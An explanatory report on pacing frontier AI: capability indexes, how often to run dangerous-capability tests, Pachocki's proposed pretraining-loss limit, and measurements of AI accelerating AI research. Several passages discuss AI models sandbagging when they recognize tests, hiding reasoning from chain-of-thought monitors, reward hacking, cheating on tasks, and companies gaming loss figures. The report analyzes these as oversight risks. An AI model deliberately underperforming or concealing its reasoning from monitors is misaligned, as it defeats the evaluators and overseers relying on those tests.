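Any one test is informative for only a short time. Early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%, so it can't be used to compare models several years apart. The index links the tests through models that took more than one of them. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability *C*, the test's difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which reflects how widely the test's questions vary in difficulty:

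expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues found the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They estimated GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

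The published index rescales the scores so that GPT-5 gets 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130. Other models are placed relative to those two, and the index now includes an uncertainty estimate for each score. According to Epoch AI's FAQ, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon when the index was launched. On the original scale, Ho and colleagues' conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. METR's own estimates were 2.3 hours with its first set of tasks and 3.6 hours with the next, so the formula's result differs from each of them by no more than they differ from each other.

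The AI Futures Project suggested that a government controlling the pace of AI development could use something like the ECI, including some secret tests that companies can't train for, to decide how much computing power companies may spend on research. A broad index suits that purpose, but it is a poor way to detect any particular danger because a single number doesn't show what a model is especially good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Similarly, a model with unusual skill in biology could have an unremarkable ECI score.

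A high index doesn't guarantee good work, either. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. If that's right, a limit on "points per year" could be strict at one level and lax at another.

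### How often to test

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months, or about 1.8 times in three months and 3.2 times in six. The trend could speed up or slow down, but a company has to assume some rate of growth when it sets its alarm threshold, because a model that scores just below the threshold will keep improving until the next test.

Suppose, as an arbitrary example, that a company decides a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time human work. METR said in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so the last column allows for a true horizon twice as long as the measured one.

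| Time between tests | Growth before the next test | Alarm level if the measurement is exact | Alarm level if the true horizon may be double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 132 hours | 66 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 90 hours | 45 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 50 hours | 25 hours |

A company that tests every six months would have to set the alarm at 25 hours, which the best public models have already passed on METR's new tasks. Testing monthly would let it set the alarm more than twice as high. A company that doesn't want to stop therefore has a reason to test often, because the longer it waits between tests, the lower the alarm has to be.

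Even these margins may be too small, because progress comes in jumps. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's central estimate of the time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. That is a 2.4-fold increase, compared with the 1.6-fold increase expected if the time horizon doubled steadily every 3.6 months. It would therefore be sensible to test after any large gain during training as well as on fixed dates. Companies can run cheap automatic tests often and reserve the slow human trials for models that come close to the alarm threshold.

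### Why the alarm may not go off

The most obvious problem is that models become too capable for the tests to measure. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* described a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March it noted that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which would have been too wide to determine whether the model had reached the limit if a rule had called for a pause at 20 hours.

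The remedy is to add longer and harder tasks, as METR did in November, but these are expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. At the current pace, the new tasks might be too easy for models within months of being finished. When a test can no longer rule out danger, the cautious course is to add safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold. Otherwise a company could keep going just because nobody had built a hard enough test.

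Weak elicitation can also cause a test to miss a dangerous capability. When METR moved to different testing software, o3's measured time horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and GPT-4o's fell from nine minutes to six. METR concluded that both models were somewhat sensitive to the tools and instructions around them. Testers can reduce the problem by trying several setups and giving the model plenty of computing power. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on tasks like those in the test. A thief with a copy of the weights could do the same, so a test without fine-tuning may underestimate what the thief could get the model to do.

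Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. A company might train its model to do badly on a test that would trigger restrictions. A model might also do it unprompted, if it recognizes that it is being tested and has a reason to hide what it can do. The AI Futures Project thinks sandbagging is probably detectable, and again suggests fine-tuning as one remedy. A model that is hiding a skill should improve suspiciously fast, because a model that really lacks the skill needs a lot of practice to acquire it. The group would also have AI auditors review a company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. But fine-tuning requires deeper access than outside testers usually get. METR examined Mythos 5.2 through an API, which lets a tester send requests to a model without handling its weights.

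Testers can also read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

This works only while models reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to scheme without leaving visible traces. Zvi tends to agree for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with such abilities might recognize those tests too. He also worries about a subtler kind of sandbagging, in which a model puts less effort into work it isn't motivated to do, without forming a plan that could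 be found in its reasoning.

Even an excellent test doesn't help if the company runs it too late. Companies often schedule their main tests before a release, but by then they may have been using the model internally for some time. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it does with its other frontier models. Some models are never released. Anthropic's August report mentioned one, "Model 2", that was for internal use only. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A rule that required tests only before release would never have applied to Model 2, even though a pause is supposed to cover models that help build their successors.

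The AI Futures Project proposes that companies let auditors see the results of tests on every internal model, and perhaps let outsiders run their own tests. Companies could also test a model before first using it internally, and at intervals during training. Partly trained models are hard to test because they may not follow instructions well enough to attempt a task. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies can instead measure how well such a model predicts scientific or technical text, which gives a continuous signal long before ordinary tests work.

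## Using pretraining loss as a shared limit

A thorough test for dangerous skills takes weeks and may be too easy for the next model. Pretraining loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts text it hasn't seen, is much easier to measure. Companies can check it at any point in a training run, without tools or graders. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that frontier companies agree on a limit for this loss and not go below it until they can understand and monitor their models better.

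### What the number measures

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. They do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

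loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This average is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%.

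Pretraining loss tracks general ability because predicting text well requires knowing a good deal about what the text describes. To predict the next line of a computer program, a model has to work out roughly what the program is for. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains this in terms of compression. A better predictor can store the same text in less space, and he thinks most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same pretraining loss performed alike on later tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data.

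Models differ only slightly in average loss, but a fall of a few hundredths may reflect a large improvement on the few tokens that are hard to predict. Very common strings, such as brackets and short words, dominate the average, and even weak models predict those well.

### Pachocki's proposal

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and on something concrete they must achieve before crossing it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He hopes this would lead to a series of further limits. To start the process, he published OpenAI's own loss figures, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

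He didn't say what the first limit should be, but he expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be or whether companies are testing for them. He also expects current methods of auditing models to get worse as models become more aware that they are being tested.

This window is an extrapolation from past progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

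Company safety policies base their thresholds on specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. No one can say which dangers would appear once a model passes a given loss limit, so it is harder to persuade a reluctant company that 0.70 is the right place to stop. But a loss limit may be the only kind of limit that could guard against a danger nobody has thought to test for.

The proposal was well received at first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while and said it could further the safety standards that companies had agreed to establish under an accord with the White House. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. According to Davidmanheim, others at OpenAI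 quickly said that the company wasn't making a specific proposal.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same set of code, which came from its own codebase and had been kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

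How soon models would reach a given loss depends heavily on which trend continues. Starting from a loss of 0.76, a model series improving at the 2026 rate would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in just over six. At the earlier rate, it would take about 2.7 years to reach 0.70 and 3.6 years to reach 0.68.

One explanation of the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), writing under a pseudonym in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in much the same way. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, which fits this account. If the account is right, the loss may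 soon start falling more slowly again. However, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The break could also be partly an artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested. OpenAI admits that its held-out test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Its chief science officer responded to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This gives some support to the catch-up explanation, since a company that hadn't stalled would have had less to catch up on.

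Capability indexes, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, show no matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a December 5 note. According to Techkoll's summary, OpenAI's models may have improved at some times mainly in predicting the next token and at other times mainly in using many tokens in a row, for instance to reason at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, but if it is correct, a limit on loss would restrict only one of two routes to a more capable model.

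### Why companies' figures cannot be compared yet

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Using the same text for both wouldn't be enough, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
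|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 nats | 0.29 |
| Company B | 320 | 0.625 | 200 nats | 0.29 |

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The last column is the total loss divided by the number of bytes and by ln 2. The two models predict the text equally well, but company B's loss per token is much lower. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, company B would already be in violation, while company A would still be well within the limit.

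Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted loss limit would make Anthropic look closer to the threshold. OpenAI staff correctly replied that the adjustment is easy, but Davidmanheim's complaint was that a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

A change in tokenizer may also distort OpenAI's own curve. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. The newer vocabulary is about twice as large, so it probably uses fewer tokens for the same text, and each token is harder to predict. If so, the uncorrected figures would understate progress between the two models.

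Measuring loss in bits per byte makes models with different tokenizers comparable, but a common test would also need suitable text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used only text more recent than the training data of every model he tested, so none of them could have memorized it. He measured loss on nine datasets in three groups: web text, code and miscellaneous. Results agreed closely between the groups but sometimes less closely between individual datasets, which is a good reason to use several. Ord had objected that a test on code makes recent models look better than they are because companies now train them on more code, but Ivanov's results suggest that this doesn't matter much.

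A common test should probably leave out text that the companies' own models wrote, since a model may predict text in its own style unusually well. A company's codebase is therefore a doubtful choice, now that AI writes so much of it. The test should also give every model the same amount of preceding text. It will need new material from time to time, and running some older models on both the old and new versions would keep the scale consistent.

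Somebody has to hold the test set and test models on it. The AI Futures Project thinks a reasonable third party could make the test set fairly easily. Running the test is harder because it requires the raw pretrained model, and companies usually give outsiders only the finished one. The third party would need access inside the company or would have to trust the company's own figures.

### Gains that the loss does not show

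Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect whatever that stage adds. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks this is one of three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of his post, gives his examples from OpenAI. The last column is a capability index whose scores are close to those of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

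| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning raised the index by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 but banned the weaker GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

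Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time. This counts against Pachocki's view that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression. His best evidence is from 2026, when models achieved much lower losses and also produced groundbreaking mathematics, but those models had also been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

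Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the pace would remain under a limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

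On these figures, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, whose models are closed. He is particularly unsure what would happen under an actual limit, when reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would be the only ways left to improve models. Companies would presumably put more effort into both, which would make the slowdown smaller.

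Pachocki acknowledged that his measure doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply for the AI Futures Project that this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful. But they also think it's plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build still smarter ones without lowering the loss, so a limit on loss alone might fail in the situation that worries people most.

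### Whether a limit would push companies toward riskier training

Kaplan's second concern is that companies unable to improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This concern is reasonable because models learn reward hacking during reinforcement learning. If two models are equally capable, the one that gained more of its ability from that stage may well be harder to trust.

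However, companies are already expanding reinforcement learning as fast as they usefully can, so a loss limit might not shift their efforts much. It could also be paired with a limit on reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues accept that a loss limit might crowd out better rules, but think having any real standard is probably worth this risk because companies could add further limits later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, was more critical and asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that all later training should be allowed.

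### Whether companies could game the number

The remaining drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company can change a model's measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A company near a loss limit would want its model to look worse than it is, unlike people who game ordinary tests, and this is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that could be extremely capable but never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite.

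An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a company could also cheat by a smaller amount. If a model put 5% of its probability on nonsense at every step, the probability of each correct token would be multiplied by 0.95, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. That equals about four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace. The company could filter out the nonsense whenever it used the model.

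It also isn't always clear what counts as cheating. A model trained to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, might for legitimate reasons be worse at predicting one token at a time. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps fine-tune the model, as they also suggest for sandbagging.

Davidmanheim concedes that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most of the alternatives. This seems right when the alternative is a written argument that a model is safe, because an auditor can check a number. But it means that a loss limit still needs auditors.

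### Discoveries that companies do not use

Under a limit on loss, researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them. This overhang of unused methods could cause a jump in capabilities once someone lifted or broke the limit, or stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that this does net harm only if the harm from the later speedup outweighs the benefit of the time gained. They would favor Pachocki's idea much more if it also restricted the buildup of unused methods. One way to do this is to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as large training runs.

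### Why limits on training compute have lost ground

The older measure is the amount of computation used in a training run, which the Future of Life Institute suggested for the pause it called for in 2023. It is practical because large runs need a lot of chips and electricity, which are hard to hide completely, and because a company knows roughly how much computation a run will use before starting it. The company can also forecast the loss, but with less certainty.

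A compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A limit of 10^26 operations would not have stopped those models, some of which advanced the frontier. A limit on loss would at least account for improvements in pretraining algorithms. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

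*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) also warned that governments were writing laws that largely assumed more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length during use. The paper cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's 2026 figures have since contradicted. The warning about the laws still holds, because a rule that covers only pretraining misses reinforcement learning and reasoning during use, whether it counts operations or measures loss.

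### What to limit besides loss

Before Anthropic replied, Mowshowitz complained that the company preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative to perplexity. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan answered that Anthropic would track its models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It would also share data with OpenAI and others, and keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan says he aims to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he describes the evidence so far as preliminary and circumstantial.

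A rule that applied when either pretraining loss or a capability index crossed a threshold could have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. It would also be harder to game, because a company would have to make its model look worse on two very different measures. But with each added measure, companies would have more to argue about before they agreed on a limit, and loss is a single number that they already record.

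The AI Futures Project analyzed the simplest version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no model to a lower loss for at least the next few months. Larsen and colleagues concluded that it "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They don't mind that nobody knows which capabilities appear at which loss, because they think companies should slow down now regardless.

Stein-Perlman was more critical, calling limits on what models can do a fundamentally bad way to set the pace, and perplexity a bad way to set such limits. He would prefer to cap computing power or, failing that, to delay the use of new models. He also objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and doubted that anyone would find a way soon. This is a problem for Pachocki's milestone. Companies would learn more about what their models are doing from a better monitor,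 but someone would still have to judge whether it was good enough to justify the next step down in loss. Pachocki's post doesn't specify who, and the AI Futures Project's support depends on a reasonable third party making that judgment.

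## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

Faster AI research is a warning sign even if no model has crossed a dangerous threshold, because it leaves less time to decide on a pause. Suppose a company would need two years to reach dangerous capabilities at its usual pace. At twice that pace it would need one year, and at five times that pace, less than five months. Governments and outside assessors don't speed up to match. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, and a company working at double speed would make 22 weeks of ordinary progress in that time.

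The acceleration can also compound, since better models do better research. Anthropic pointed out in June that public tests show a lot about what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

### Code, research and progress

People often confuse the share of code that AI writes, the share of research that it leads, and how much it speeds up overall progress. Each can change a great deal with little change in the others.

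Code is the easiest output to count. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic by May 2026, and in the second quarter of the year contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain by assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried showed a researcher's total output more than doubling. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption is generous, because code now takes so little effort to produce that people have little reason to keep it short.

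Measuring how much AI helps a person is hard. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, so speed tends to rise more than value.

Controlled trials have given lower figures. METR found that early-2025 tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer on their tasks. In a later trial, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but neither result clearly differed from zero. METR believes the tools helped by then, but that the trial missed much of the benefit because some developers and tasks had dropped out.

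A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain between two models from the same year, but the pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result.

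### Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research

Anthropic tried to measure the share of its research led by AI directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It used its own models to rate how far Claude, rather than a person, was leading the company's research and development. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

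Claude models rated Claude's own contribution, so the share will be too high if they overrate it. Switching to a different rating model could also change the figure even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could reduce both problems by having people score a random sample, or by letting an outsider repeat the ratings with another company's model.

Even an accurate measure of AI's share of the work wouldn't show how much faster research is going. Suppose AI took over 26% of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and did it instantly, while everything else went at the old speed. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times, as fast. At a share of 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. In practice, AI also helps with work that people lead and takes some time to do its own. But the calculation shows that most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the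 last few tasks.

The share is also hard to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% by about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026. Such a short record cannot give a company several months' warning.

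### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI measured how often its agents succeed at the work researchers give them. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures are not comparable to Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of all research work, because OpenAI counted only tasks that somebody had chosen to give to an agent.

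Success varied widely by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers had agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. The median in October was $2,400 at list prices, four times the mid-August median.

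OpenAI had explained its approach in September, in an earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably overstates the agents' success rate, since outcomes are least clear in open-ended research. But as the agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, which holds the success rate down.

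The September figures also show that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor, but very little of their output was high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than such numbers suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the computing power available for experiments had also grown.

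### METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best outside evidence on overall progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews with staff. The team also examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including data on unreleased models.

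The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Progress was already fast in the earlier period, which began at about the time when, by Epoch AI's account, reasoning models had almost doubled the rate of progress.

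Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR settled on about two times but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and many research tasks are not well specified.

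AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it in the next year. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't examine it.

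The result surprised even people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The estimate based on public models alone was about 1.7 times, and including the latest internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who judged the pace only by released models would therefore have underestimated it somewhat.

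### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Researchers improve the algorithms but don't make the chips arrive faster. If algorithms and chips used to contribute equally to progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

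Better algorithms in turn require both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra assumes a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms, which requires four to nine times as much effective labor. She then raises this to perhaps ten times, because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to her figure, but the surveys above give reason not to rely on their report.

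Ten times here means that everyone thinks, reads, writes and attends meetings ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Greenblatt used the same definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic was getting even a fourfold gain of this kind. Either he was badly wrong or something besides faster researchers was contributing.

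### Tadepalli's objection

Karthik Tadepalli thinks it was research compute, the computing power a company uses for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that researchers who have more ideas need more chips to test them. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. He uses a model of Greenblatt's:

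progress in algorithms = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With each input measured relative to its former level, the model gives these results:

| Effective labor | Research compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 times | unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | unchanged | 2.1 times |

A doubling of progress could therefore mean that AI nearly quadrupled the researchers' effective labor, or that AI only doubled it while the company doubled research compute. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI itself, which is why Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

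METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a company can run many more small experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli's account also makes the numbers more plausible. Using Greenblatt's exponents, algorithms that improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would require 5.3 to 7.4 times the labor if research compute stayed on its previous trend. If compute rose in step with labor, 2.5 to 3 times as much of each would be enough.

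But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments can't be used for training or paying customers, so the company may not have been able to expand research compute enough to keep up with its researchers. Epoch AI's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This shows that Anthropic had much more compute, but not that it used more of it for experiments. And to explain an acceleration, research compute would have to have grown faster than before, because steady growth would have helped in the earlier period too.

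How much of the acceleration is due to AI also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI also caused the acceleration from those chips. METR and Tadepalli could both be right if METR was asking what would have happened without AI and Tadepalli was dividing the credit among inputs such as AI and chips.

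### Restricting compute or restricting the use of AI

For planning a pause, it is useful to know how removing one input to AI research would change the pace of progress. Suppose that pace has doubled. If the increase came entirely from AI labor, barring companies from using AI in research would return them to their old pace. If labor and research compute each doubled, the same ban would leave progress at 1.4 times the old pace, because companies would still have the extra chips.

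A limit on research compute doesn't depend on who is right. In Greenblatt's model, halving the current pace only by cutting research compute requires a cut of about 79%, whatever caused the acceleration. This supports Tadepalli's view that the evidence favors restricting research compute, although 79% is a very large cut. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. If the company's total compute stayed the same, algorithms would improve at about 58% of the previous rate.

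A fixed limit on research compute would become weaker as AI improved. If AI raised effective labor to ten times today's level and research compute stayed the same, progress would still be 3.5 times as fast under the model. The limit would have to tighten over time, and it should cover the chips that run AI systems doing research as well as those that run their experiments. The exponents are rough and may not hold for changes this large. If researchers with few chips soon run out of useful things to do, cutting compute would slow progress more than the model predicts.

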